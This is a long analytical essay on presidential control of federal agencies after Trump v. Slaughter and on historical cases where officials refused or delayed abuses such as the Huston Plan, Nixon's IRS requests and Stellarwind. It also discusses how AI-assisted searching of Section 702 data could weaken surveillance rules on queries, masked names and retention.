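Some people would welcome much of what Rozenshtein fears. Voters elect the president but not the officials who work for the president. If those officials can delay a lawful order or wait for the next election, whether the president's programme is carried out depends on people nobody elected. On this view, such delay is a defect in a democracy, and AI that carried out lawful orders promptly would help to fix it.

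Presidents of both parties have had this complaint. The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describe how Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Roosevelt had won the 1932 election and wanted the FTC to support his New Deal, but Humphrey had five years left to serve and refused to resign. Later, a committee Roosevelt set up called agencies like the FTC a "headless 'fourth branch.'" In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed two Democrats from the same commission because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

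### From Article II to *Trump v. Slaughter*

Unitary executive theory is the constitutional version of this complaint. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". No president could execute all the laws alone, so officials do most of the work. Supporters of the theory reason that these officials are using the president's power, and that a president can answer for their actions only if free to dismiss them.

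This argument is about who controls the choices that the law leaves open. People often confuse it with the much stronger claim that a president can ignore some laws. Justice Department lawyers made that stronger claim in defence of George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance.

The Constitution does not mention dismissing officials, except by impeachment. The First Congress debated the question in 1789 while creating the first departments. James Madison wanted a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officials up to the president, and from the president to the community. Congress then passed laws on the assumption that the president could dismiss department heads. In 1926 the Supreme Court relied on this history in *Myers v. United States* and ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

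Nine years later the Court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Humphrey had died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The justices unanimously held that Congress could forbid a president to dismiss FTC commissioners except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They reasoned that the commissioners' work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not really an exercise of executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

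The best-known attack on this exception came from Justice Antonin Scalia in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). After Watergate, Congress had provided for independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials and whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. Seven justices upheld the law over Scalia's lone dissent. He argued that Article II gives the president all of the executive power, that prosecuting people is plainly part of it, and that a law taking away any of the president's control over it is therefore invalid.

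Scalia also made a practical argument, quoting Robert Jackson's 1940 warning, as Attorney General, that prosecutors can pick a person first and then look for a crime. Scalia argued that voters could blame the president if an ordinary prosecutor did this, but that nobody would have to answer for an independent counsel who did. Many Democrats came to share this worry after an independent counsel spent years investigating Bill Clinton, and Congress let the law lapse in 1999.

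The Court moved towards Scalia's position in two later cases. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees company auditors. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause, while the president needed cause to dismiss the commissioners. The Court rejected this double protection, writing that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". In *Seila Law* (2020) it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal without cause, but it left the 1935 exception in place for commissions with several members.

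*Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, ended that exception. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the Democrats Trump had dismissed, had sued to get her job back. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the law protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal violates the separation of powers, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in federal court. The majority classed all of this as executive power and concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people in charge of it for any reason.

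According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling covers only FTC commissioners, though members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection too. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. It postponed the question of specialised courts such as the Tax Court and did not say whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called the majority's language "extraordinarily broad" in the ABA Journal and noted that it made no exception for the civil service.

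*Slaughter* changes little about who commands the intelligence agencies, because presidents could already dismiss the heads of the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. It has more effect on the bodies around them, such as PCLOB and the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenting justices, argued that the majority had misread the history. In 1789, she wrote, the House decided only that a president could dismiss officials without Congress's permission, and did not consider whether Congress could set conditions on dismissal. Both sides cite Madison, who said there might be strong reasons why the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. The majority replies that Madison's proposal let the president dismiss the comptroller. Sotomayor also argued that the majority had turned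 a duty to execute the laws faithfully into permission to defy them, since the law protecting commissioners was one of those laws.

The history looks more divided than the majority allows. But even if the majority's reading of Article II is correct, it would not show that presidential control is more democratic. The majority bases that conclusion on a claim about elections, that when officials use power badly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire".

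### What an election can check

Voters can punish a president only if they find out what the president did, care enough to change their votes, and get the chance to vote. When surveillance is secret, they often don't find out. Just Security's *When the President Does It …* recounts that in July 1970 Tom Huston, a White House aide, told Richard Nixon in writing that the break-ins Huston was recommending were "clearly illegal" and amounted to burglary. Nixon approved them. Voters did not know this when they re-elected him in 1972 with 49 of the 50 states. The plan came out the next year because John Dean, the White House counsel, had kept a copy in his safe and gave it to a judge, but by then Nixon could not run again.

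Other presidents have exceeded their powers more openly. In 1861, without Congress's authority, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. He then told Congress what he had done and asked it to approve. Voters and legislators can judge open conduct like Lincoln's much better than secret conduct like Nixon's.

Political surveillance, such as Lyndon Johnson's checks on Barry Goldwater's staff in 1964, can also distort the election in which voters are supposed to punish it. A president who gains an advantage this way becomes less accountable to voters as presidential control over the agencies grows.

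An FBI agent who refuses to wiretap someone without a FISA order is following a law that an elected Congress passed and an elected president signed, so the refusal does not override an election. The democratic argument is much stronger against an official who quietly stalls a lawful policy out of dislike for it, because that official is substituting a personal preference for the voters' choice. Calling this "friction" understates the problem. In practice it may be unclear which of these an official is doing, because people disagree about what is lawful, and the first to decide are usually lawyers who work for the president.

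Nixon's view of the law gave officials little basis for refusing a president's orders. In a 1977 television interview, he said that "when the President does it, that means that it is not illegal". In an essay weeks later, he wrote that he did not think presidents were above the law, but that in an emergency they must be able to protect subordinates from legal penalties. Just Security points out that the emergency he cited, a wave of domestic bombings, was far less serious than those Lincoln and Roosevelt had faced.

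Even some supporters of presidential control doubt that elections are enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote separately that "while electoral accountability is a good thing, it cannot be the only thing". Congress had let commissions make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed presidents would not control them. The president now gets all these powers at once. A company that fends off one agency's investigation might then face a rule against its business practices from a second agency and prosecution by a third. Gorsuch mentioned the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who in 2025 hinted at action against broadcasters over a late-night host's remarks.

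Gorsuch also saw no easy way for Congress to take the powers back. It granted them by simple majorities, but a president can veto a bill to remove them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He therefore wants the courts to limit what Congress can delegate. His concurrence weakens the idea that *Slaughter* by itself makes government more democratic, because he considers the ruling safe only if somebody also reduces the powers the president has just acquired.

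### J. Edgar Hoover's independence

The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover is the strongest historical example of the harm an independent bureaucracy can do. Hoover ran the Bureau for 48 years under eight presidents, and during that time it started both COINTELPRO and its mail opening on its own initiative. Voters had no way to remove him, and none of the eight presidents did so. Anyone who wants officials to be able to resist a president has to explain how to keep them from abusing that independence as Hoover did.

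The Court treats the power to dismiss officials as the remedy, but presidents already had that power over Hoover, because no law protected his job. Johnson could have let him retire at 70, but in 1964 he waived the government's retirement age so that Hoover could stay. Hoover was independent because he was popular, kept files on powerful people and did political favours for the White House. A legal right to dismiss a director does not help much when the president fears the director or finds them useful.

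Presidential control would not have prevented the other abuses of the period either. Operation CHAOS and the IRS's special unit both began under pressure from the White House. Hoover's independence once helped stop a president's illegal plan. When Hoover learned that Nixon had approved Huston's proposals, he complained to the Attorney General, John Mitchell, who had not known about them. Nixon backed down after Mitchell told him to.

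Hoover warned that mail opening was illegal and that word of it would probably leak to the press. He was hardly defending civil liberties, since COINTELPRO was still running at the time. The same independence that let him obstruct a president who wanted to harass citizens also let him harass them himself.

The argument is still right that officials who can defy a president need supervision from somewhere else. In 1976 Congress tried to prevent another Hoover by limiting FBI directors to a single ten-year term, but it did not protect them from dismissal. In 2017 Trump dismissed James Comey, who had served less than four years, while the Bureau was investigating possible links between Trump's campaign and Russia.

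### The scrutable state

AI provides another argument for central control. If software did more of the government's work and recorded its reasons, courts and Congress might understand that work better than they understand a human bureaucracy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* develops this idea as "scrutability", or how easily outsiders can understand what the government does.

The paper's argument starts with the "capability-accountability trap". Governments hire experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and voters then cannot understand the experts' work. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one technical case that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency". Courts therefore came to check mainly whether agencies had followed the right procedure, and the procedures multiplied until they too were hard to understand. A recent revision of the limit on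 fine-particle air pollution changed only one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

The paper distinguishes between knowing who is responsible for a decision and knowing why they made it. *Slaughter* helps with responsibility, because the president now answers for the FTC, but it does not help anyone understand the FTC's reasons. The paper also expresses doubt that the public can keep track of everything a president is now nominally responsible for. AI might help here by translating technical records and identifying the assumptions on which a decision depends, at a cost a court or congressional office could afford.

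The paper attaches conditions to this hope. Agencies would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, its test results, how they monitor it and which version they used. They would also need a rule for deciding when an update amounts to a change in policy. For example, if a new version began rejecting disability claims that the old one would have accepted, the agency might have to consult the public as though it had rewritten the eligibility rules. Judges would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI for accuracy and fairness, rather than because its staff were experts.

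The history of surveillance gives the idea some support. The FBI's systems log its searches for Americans, so Justice Department lawyers can separate typing errors from serious violations. Church Committee staff, by contrast, had to reconstruct COINTELPRO from thousands of pages of Bureau documents.

But someone outside the agency has to be able to see what it is doing. The NSA's daily checks of Americans' phone records broke the FISA Court's rules for more than two years. A programmer with access could have quickly discovered this, but the court did not know until the government's own lawyers told it.

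The scrutable-state argument has a serious gap when applied to intelligence. The paper is mainly about ordinary regulation, where agencies publish their rules and a company that dislikes one can sue and obtain the record. People under surveillance rarely know that they have anything to challenge. The law on public consultation exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and agencies can classify their records. Even a complete dossier could therefore be available only to the executive branch.

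Central records could also give a president more power over staff. Software that logs every step of a task shows which employee delayed it, which would help an inspector looking for negligence but also a White House looking for people to dismiss. The logs may also differ from what actually determined the software's output. The paper accepts that checking an AI system's real reasons is still speculative and depends on further research into how such systems work.

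Still, *Slaughter* may make record-keeping more useful to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could also require a commission to have a quorum, or a vote from the minority party, before it acts. Congress may now find it easier to make an agency keep records than to protect an official who objects. Those records would restrain a president only if Congress or a court could read them without the president's permission.

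## Whether officials' refusals stopped abuses in the past

The case against automating government rests on the assumption that human officials sometimes refuse bad orders or, in the words of Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, "slow-roll" them. Past cases can show how much abuse such officials prevented.

Officials who dislike an order can refuse it openly, delay it or tell outsiders about it. A president's order can also fail without any resistance, because the agency has too few people to carry it out.

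### Hoover and the Huston Plan

J. Edgar Hoover's objection to the Huston Plan in 1970 is well documented, but it is an awkward example for anyone who hopes that conscience restrains officials. The plan would have let intelligence agencies open mail, break into homes and intercept more of Americans' international messages. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), which drew on more than 40 interviews about the plan, show that Hoover was almost alone in opposing it.

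Hoover had cut back the FBI's break-ins and bugging in the mid-1960s. William Sullivan, his head of domestic intelligence, worked with the White House aide Tom Huston to reverse this, while assuring Hoover in memos that he opposed the change. Huston told the Church Committee that the drafting group first got approval from the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, hoping that Hoover would then go along. Hoover signed the group's report but added footnotes objecting to the proposed methods. Two of the other directors were so annoyed that they wanted him to withdraw the footnotes or let them add their own.

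Richard Nixon approved the plan, but he and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, left Huston to sign the order. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and an assistant joked that the White House had passed it "down about as low as it could go". Hoover then came closer to demanding a signature than to refusing. He wrote to Attorney General John Mitchell that the FBI would carry out the plan if Mitchell or the president explicitly told it to, and that it would keep asking for authorisation in individual cases.

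Nixon later said that Hoover's warning about leaks was what persuaded him. Mitchell had passed on the warning and added that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit. Hoover risked little by objecting, because he had Mitchell's support, an old friendship with Nixon and, as Sullivan pointed out, his files.

Several military officers also avoided involvement. Colonel Rudolph Keller of the Air Force dropped out after the first meeting and later said the proposals were illegal, although no witness remembered him raising the law at the time. The Army's representative, Colonel John Downie, said the Army would stay out of domestic intelligence. Christopher Pyle had exposed the Army's surveillance of civilians five months earlier, and Downie was preparing for Senate hearings on it. He told the Church Committee that without this scrutiny, the Army would have resisted far less.

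Nixon's retreat did not end the practices. The CIA went on opening mail, and the number of Americans on the NSA's watch list kept growing until 1973. The FBI began using younger informants on campuses and in 1971 resumed recording the information on the outside of suspects' mail. The Church Committee found that the FBI also accepted copies of opened letters from the CIA for three years after Hoover had told Nixon that opening them was illegal. Hoover's objection probably prevented a large-scale return to break-ins, which the FBI afterwards used only in isolated cases.

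The White House soon found other people to do break-ins. In July 1971, after a former defence analyst, Daniel Ellsberg, leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, Nixon's aides created a small unit known as the "Plumbers" to stop leaks. That September two of its members, the former CIA officer E. Howard Hunt and the former FBI agent G. Gordon Liddy, organised a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. In 1972 they organised the break-ins at the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building. The Church Committee found no link between the Plumbers and an interagency intelligence committee that grew out of Huston's proposals, so the unit was not simply a continuation of the Huston Plan. But Nixon's aides did not trust the FBI with this kind of work, and nobody in the White House with Hoover's standing objected.

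The move made the abuse smaller and clumsier. The burglars found nothing useful at the psychiatrist's office, and the police caught them at the Watergate after a night guard noticed tape on a door. A president with capable AI might not have to rely on such incompetent operatives, at least for surveillance.

### Nixon's tax commissioners

Nixon also wanted the IRS to investigate his opponents. His first IRS commissioner, Randolph Thrower, resisted pressure from the White House and asked to see the president. Nixon would not meet him, and Thrower lost his job in 1971. In a conversation taped that May, Nixon said he wanted a commissioner who would go after "our enemies" and leave friends alone, and he then chose Johnnie Walters.

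White House aides had already begun compiling an "enemies list" when John Dean, the White House counsel, gave IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters a separate, longer list in September 1972. It named about 490 people who worked for or gave money to George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and Dean asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters replied that this would make Watergate look like a "Sunday school picnic" and took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Nixon was recorded talking about firing Shultz but never did. Walters locked the list in a safe and later gave it to Congress's joint committee on taxation, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had singled out the people on it.

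Walters's refusal worked, even though Nixon had chosen him in the hope that he would obey. But it did not cover everything the IRS was doing. John Ehrlichman, another Nixon aide, pressed the agency over the taxes of Larry O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, and agents interviewed O'Brien during the campaign. The special unit that kept files on activist groups had opened under Thrower and kept running under Walters. A third commissioner, Donald Alexander, closed it in August 1973.

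Thrower and Walters could easily tell that a request to audit the president's opponents was not ordinary tax work. The special unit may have drawn less resistance because it had an official name, a staff and a stated purpose of finding tax violations.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

Elliot Richardson became Attorney General in May 1973 after promising senators that he would dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, only for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox went to court to obtain Nixon's tape recordings. On 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox, and Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the third-ranking official, believed the president had the right to give the order and carried it out that evening.

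The refusals protected Cox for only a few hours, but they showed the public that something was badly wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people sent telegrams to Washington, and the House began to consider impeachment. Within days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes he had been withholding, and he soon had to accept a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. The following July, Jaworski won a Supreme Court case for access to more tapes, and Nixon resigned in August.

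*Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), by the law professor Jennifer Nou, compares open defiance by career officials with civil disobedience, in which people break a rule publicly and accept the consequences. The comparison also fits Richardson, though he was a political appointee. His refusal could not keep Cox in the job, so its effect depended on how Congress, the courts and the public reacted.

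A similar refusal in February 2025 had less effect. Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, resigned rather than ask a court to drop corruption charges against Mayor Eric Adams. She wrote that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in return, which the lawyers denied. Several colleagues resigned too, but other Justice Department lawyers signed the request. Congress did not open an impeachment inquiry. The judge dismissed the charges permanently, which at least prevented the administration from pressuring the mayor by threatening to revive them.

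### The Justice Department in March 2004

The Justice Department's revolt over Stellarwind, George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme, happened in secret. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, and the Attorney General certified each renewal as lawful. Jack Goldsmith, who had recently taken charge of the office that advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the existing legal opinions could not support part of the programme, especially the bulk collection of records showing who emailed whom.

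On 10 March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. Two senior White House officials went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's approval for the warrantless surveillance programme. He refused and told them that Comey was in charge. President Bush renewed the programme the next day with the White House counsel's signature instead. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller, Jack Goldsmith of the Office of Legal Counsel and other officials prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to changes. He was running for re-election that year, and the loss of the Justice Department's leadership would have been hard to explain.

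The officials acted on a legal judgement, and most of them wanted the programme to continue in some form. They risked their careers, but none lost a job over it. Their revolt led the NSA to stop the bulk collection of email records later that month, but the agency resumed it in July, less than four months later, with an order from the FISA Court. The wiretapping and the collection of phone records continued throughout. Whether the revolt succeeded depends on whether the problem was the lack of court approval or the collection itself.

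Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the same department, called *The New York Times* from a pay phone and became one of the sources for the December 2005 article that revealed the wiretapping. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and he faced possible prosecution until the government dropped the case in 2011. Tamm had much less power than Comey and ran a greater personal risk, but he helped start a public debate about the wiretapping, which the officials' threat to resign had not done.

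### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to break down the doors and drag lawmakers out, and that he did not do so. Yoon denied giving such an order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he told reinforcements to wait before crossing a bridge on the way to parliament. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell them what the flight was for.

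About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said parliament was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Forethought uses this case as its example, and it is a good one. Yoon needed hundreds of people to act immediately, with almost no preparation, against unarmed civilians in front of cameras. The officers also had reason to remember that South Korean courts had convicted the generals behind the coup of 1979 and 1980. They were in danger whether they refused and Yoon won or obeyed and he lost. Prosecutors later charged Kwak for sending troops at all.

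Delay mattered in Seoul in 2024 because lawmakers needed only a couple of hours to vote down martial law. An official who delays a surveillance programme by a month achieves much less, because the programme may run for decades.

### Years of compliance

Refusals like these are rare in the records of the programmes the Church Committee investigated. COINTELPRO, SHAMROCK and the CIA's mail opening each ran for fifteen years or more, and very few participants objected. When asked whether anyone had discussed COINTELPRO's legal authority during those years, the former head of the FBI's Racial Intelligence Section told the Church Committee, "No, we never gave it a thought." Senator Walter Mondale asked Huston whether any of the officials who drafted the 1970 proposals had said they could not recommend something because it was illegal. Huston said no. He thought many of them had known about such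 methods for a long time.

Legal doubts, where they existed, did little to stop the abuses. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA from 1966 to 1973, said he had assumed that an earlier director had "made his legal peace" with the mail project. When the FBI had a chance to take over the project, it declined because of the cost, the staff required and the security problems. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission told the Army that its monitoring of amateur radio was illegal and that the Attorney General disapproved, but the Army continued for two more years.

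The Church Committee offered ordinary explanations: field agents were unsure of the law, they wanted to please their superiors, and no intelligence agent had ever been prosecuted for this kind of work. Sullivan compared himself and his colleagues to soldiers, who do not ask whether it is legal to shoot an enemy.

The mail project also shows that an agency may need only a few willing people to carry out an abuse. The Rockefeller Commission's *The CIA's Mail Intercepts*, a chapter of a 1975 presidential inquiry's report, records that the CIA had eight full-time employees and a few part-timers opening letters in late 1955. They could open "only a very limited number", but by 1959 the CIA was opening more than 13,000 letters a year.

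In January 1954, postal inspectors refused to go further with the CIA's mail project without approval from higher up. Allen Dulles, then the CIA's director, met the Postmaster General, Arthur Summerfield, and apparently did not mention that the agency was opening letters. Summerfield raised no objection. A later Postmaster General, J. Edward Day, testified that when Dulles offered to tell him something "very secret" in 1961, Day said he would rather not know. When a Senate subcommittee began asking about mail in 1965, CIA officials considered suspending the project but kept it going, partly because they could remove the equipment from the post office at an hour's notice.

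William Cotter, a former CIA officer, became Chief Postal Inspector in April 1969. His predecessor could have testified under oath that he thought the CIA was only copying envelopes, but Cotter could not, because he knew that it opened letters. At first he promised not to act without consulting the CIA. He grew more worried, especially after an association of scientists wrote to him in 1971 about possible mail opening. Howard Osborn, the CIA's director of security, testified to the Church Committee that Cotter's "strong and overriding concern" was one reason he recommended ending the project. The CIA stopped it in 1973, when the Watergate scandal had also made exposure more likely.

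Rulers can make refusal less likely by choosing whom they employ. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens studied the security forces of autocrats in Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. She found that rulers who mainly feared a coup split these forces into rival agencies and recruited from narrow, loyal groups. Such forces tended to be more violent, partly because they had few connections with the population and so knew less about whom to target. If AI surveillance could supply that knowledge, an autocrat would lose less by employing only loyalists.

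### What made resistance effective

The law professor Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, rejects both the fear of an all-powerful "deep state" and the hope that officials can take the place of Congress and the courts. In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), she emphasises that officials' influence depends largely on their formal role in decisions, and that political leaders have many ways to overrule them. This fits the American cases. Walters had leverage because he controlled tax audits, and the Justice Department had it because Bush wanted the department to certify his programme, but a clerk who refused to file a COINTELPRO memo would have had none.

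Officials in formal roles could seldom stop an abuse by refusing to take part, because a president could usually find someone else, as Nixon did with Bork. Refusals had the largest effects when the public already knew what was happening or the president feared that it would find out. Fear of disclosure was part of the objections of Hoover, the Army and Cotter, and it gave Bush a reason to negotiate with Comey. This evidence suggests that disclosure and the fear of it have restrained presidents more than refusals have.

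Reporting misconduct internally was a poor substitute for refusing to take part. In 1973 the CIA's new director, James Schlesinger, ordered employees to report anything that might violate the agency's charter. In May the inspector general's office gave him a list that included mail opening and Operation CHAOS. According to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of American counterintelligence, the counterintelligence staff's questionable activities were not an issue again until *The New York Times* wrote about domestic spying in December 1974.

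One dissenter can expose an abuse by leaking, but refusing to take part doesn't stop it if someone else obeys. The agencies found enough willing people for every programme that the Church Committee examined, so large staffs are probably a check on abuse mainly because they include more people who might leak. If AI took over most of the agencies' work, it would replace few officials who would have refused and many who might have leaked.

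The sample exaggerates the importance of leaks, however, because historians can study only the abuses that became known, and leaks are one of the main ways that happens. The sample is likely to miss secret programmes that officials quietly shut down or that nobody disclosed. The Church Committee's access to the agencies' files reduces this problem, because its staff could find programmes that had already ended in secret, such as the FBI's own mail opening.

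Successful refusals are also easy to miss. Mitchell told the Church Committee that people had suggested individual parts of the Huston Plan to him before July 1970 and that he had turned them down. Those refusals caused no scandal, and few people would know of them if the whole plan had not come out. Presidents may have held back some orders because they expected officials to refuse. The known cases can therefore show what made a refusal effective, but not how often refusals, or the expectation of them, prevented an abuse.

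## Whether surveillance rules still work when AI does the searching

Congress, the courts and the agencies wrote most surveillance rules around things a human analyst does, such as choosing a foreign target, searching for an American's name, asking to see a name hidden in a report, or marking a message as worth keeping. Each act leaves a record or requires someone's approval. If software can get the same result without the act, an agency can follow the rule and the American still loses the protection.

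Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center made this argument in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Just Security, July 2026). In one of her examples, an analyst asks a language model who is organising a protest. Suppose the protest is outside a foreign consulate in Chicago and the analyst has access to messages collected under Section 702. In one message, an American student tells a cousin abroad, who is a surveillance target, that the buses are booked for Saturday and Sam is bringing the megaphone. The model names the student, even though the message doesn't contain the word "protest" and the analyst has never heard of the student.

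### Choosing targets and deleting messages

The student's message is in the database because an NSA analyst decided that the cousin met the targeting rules. The law doesn't cap the number of targets, but each decision takes an analyst time. Patel expects that AI could speed up this work and greatly enlarge the pool of targets. More targets would bring in more Americans' messages, even if every decision followed the rules.

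She points out that the scale of the NSA's bulk phone records programme and its "abouts" collection helped to end both. Similar growth under Section 702 might never become public, because the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. No public evidence links the recent rise in targets to AI.

Retention rules are supposed to limit the damage by making agencies delete what they don't need. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed messages after about five years. They can keep a message longer if it contains foreign intelligence, though a senior official sometimes has to justify this in writing. People could read only a small part of what the agencies collected, so most of it reached the deadline unread.

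A model can read all the collected messages and draft a justification for each. An official would still have to sign, but the signature might mean little. If a model drafted 100,000 justifications, an official who spent one minute on each would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Analysts might also keep more material themselves, hoping a model would later find a connection in it.

Ordinary software has already weakened the five-year rule at the FBI, according to the FISA Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The Bureau's deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed by a person and keep it longer, but automatic alerts in the same system were also adding markings. One alert labelled emails and chats as empty, sometimes wrongly. The FBI switched it off in October 2024 but could not tell the software's markings from those made by people.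 The court thought this alert had done little harm, since items marked as empty probably contained little.

A separate coding error in 2020 stopped the same system from deleting some emails and chats. The FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items collected under several parts of FISA. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deadline, and 193 reports or other disclosures included information from them. The FBI later deleted nearly all of the items. These events show that an agency can lose track of whether a person ever made the decision that a rule requires, though none of them involved a language model.

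### Hidden names

If the NSA writes a report about the cousin, it will normally mask the student's name, replacing it with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the NSA, which considers whether the reader needs it and records its decision.

Even when a name is masked, the rest of the report may identify the person. A report might say that USP1 studies engineering in Chicago, has a cousin in a particular foreign city and hired buses for a Saturday in May. A colleague who knew the student could always have guessed the name. A model can compare the details in thousands of reports with other reports and with what it learned in training. The reader gets a name without submitting a request, and Patel warns that there may be no obvious record of how. The guess could lead the FBI to open a file on the student or an immigration officer to examine the student more closely.

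An agency could log every question its analysts put to a model. The log would help an investigator afterwards, but it would not be a substitute for having the agency that wrote the report decide whether the reader should have the name.

### A question with no name in it

The rules on searching matter most in the student's case, and they can cover searches run by AI. FISA defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications from the stored data, and does not require a person to type the terms. If a model finds the student's name and then searches for it, it is using an American's name as a term, so the rules for US-person queries should apply. The agency would have to build its software to recognise and record such searches.

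The gap is in the previous step, because a language model can match the meaning of a question to the meaning of a message. The analyst's question therefore contains no name, email address or telephone number, and the student's name appears only in the answer. At the FBI, the analyst would not have to give the written reason required specifically for US-person queries or get advance approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the query would not be included in the published count.

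The question could still be illegal, because a query must be reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence whether or not it names an American. A question about a purely domestic protest would fail that test, but one about a protest at a consulate might pass if the analyst suspected that a foreign government was behind it, as Presidents Johnson and Nixon suspected of the antiwar movement.

An improper question would also be harder to catch. According to PCLOB, the FBI's auditors and Justice Department lawyers each check every query the Bureau labels a US-person query, but only a sample of the rest. An open-ended question to a model would fall into the sampled group unless the rules changed. So in the student's case, whether anyone checked the search would depend on how the analyst phrased it.

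The model might also have picked the wrong student. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and an agency can require each answer to cite the messages behind it, so an analyst can check who booked the buses. Predictions are harder to check, because if a model predicts that someone is likely to become violent and nothing happens, the model may have been wrong or something may have changed the person's mind. Patel adds that intelligence reports must identify their sources and separate facts from inferences, and she doubts that a language model can meet those standards.

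### The FBI's participants filter

Much simpler software has already let FBI staff find Americans' messages without triggering the query rules. In 2014, the Bureau added a menu called the participants filter to one of its main systems for storing intercepted messages. Nothing public suggests that the filter used AI. After searching for a foreign target's messages, an agent could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, see how often each person appeared, and select one person's messages to read.

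The FBI regarded using the filter as sorting the results of a search it had already run. In 2018, Congress defined "query" and required the Bureau to record each query term that identified an American. Even after the Bureau and Congress tightened the query rules, agents could use the filter without giving a reason or getting approval, and it did not record what they selected.

Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem in August 2024, while reviewing an FBI field office. They took until February 2025 to conclude that selecting a person from the list was a query, because it made the system run a new search with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off on their instructions. The FISA Court described the episode in its opinion the next month, noting that the department had no historical data to check whether the searches had been lawful. The court approved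 the FBI's procedures for another year.

PCLOB's staff gave a more favourable account. According to their report, except in rare cases, the filter showed agents only messages that their first search had already returned. An agent who had properly pulled up the cousin's messages could have scrolled through them and found the student's, so the staff judged the risk to privacy "likely to have been minimal". The Justice Department thought that most, though not necessarily all, of the filter searches would have met the basic test for a query, and its investigation found no sign that anyone had used the filter for an improper search about an American. Later in 2025 the FBI rebuilt the tool to record each use and prompt agents with the usual questions, and switched it back on with the department's agreement.

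The rules on US-person queries exist to control when an agent singles out an American in data the agency already has. The filter made that easier, even though it gave agents no new messages. The finding of no improper searches is weak evidence, because the filter had kept no record of searches.

The PCLOB staff's reasoning would be much less reassuring if applied to AI. The filter worked on the results of one search, which might cover a single target. A model could work on the whole database, and any message it found would also be one the agency already had. If already having the messages made a search harmless, there would be no reason to restrict any search of the database.

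The dispute returned a year later. On 17 March 2026 a FISA Court judge renewed approval of Section 702 collection but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). *The New York Times* had reported that the judge ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools because narrowing the results of a search about a foreigner to one American's messages turns the search into a US-person query. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm those details but obtained the administration's unclassified talking points, according to which the court found that the approach "could present deficiencies". The administration had until 16 April to appeal or to correct the problem.

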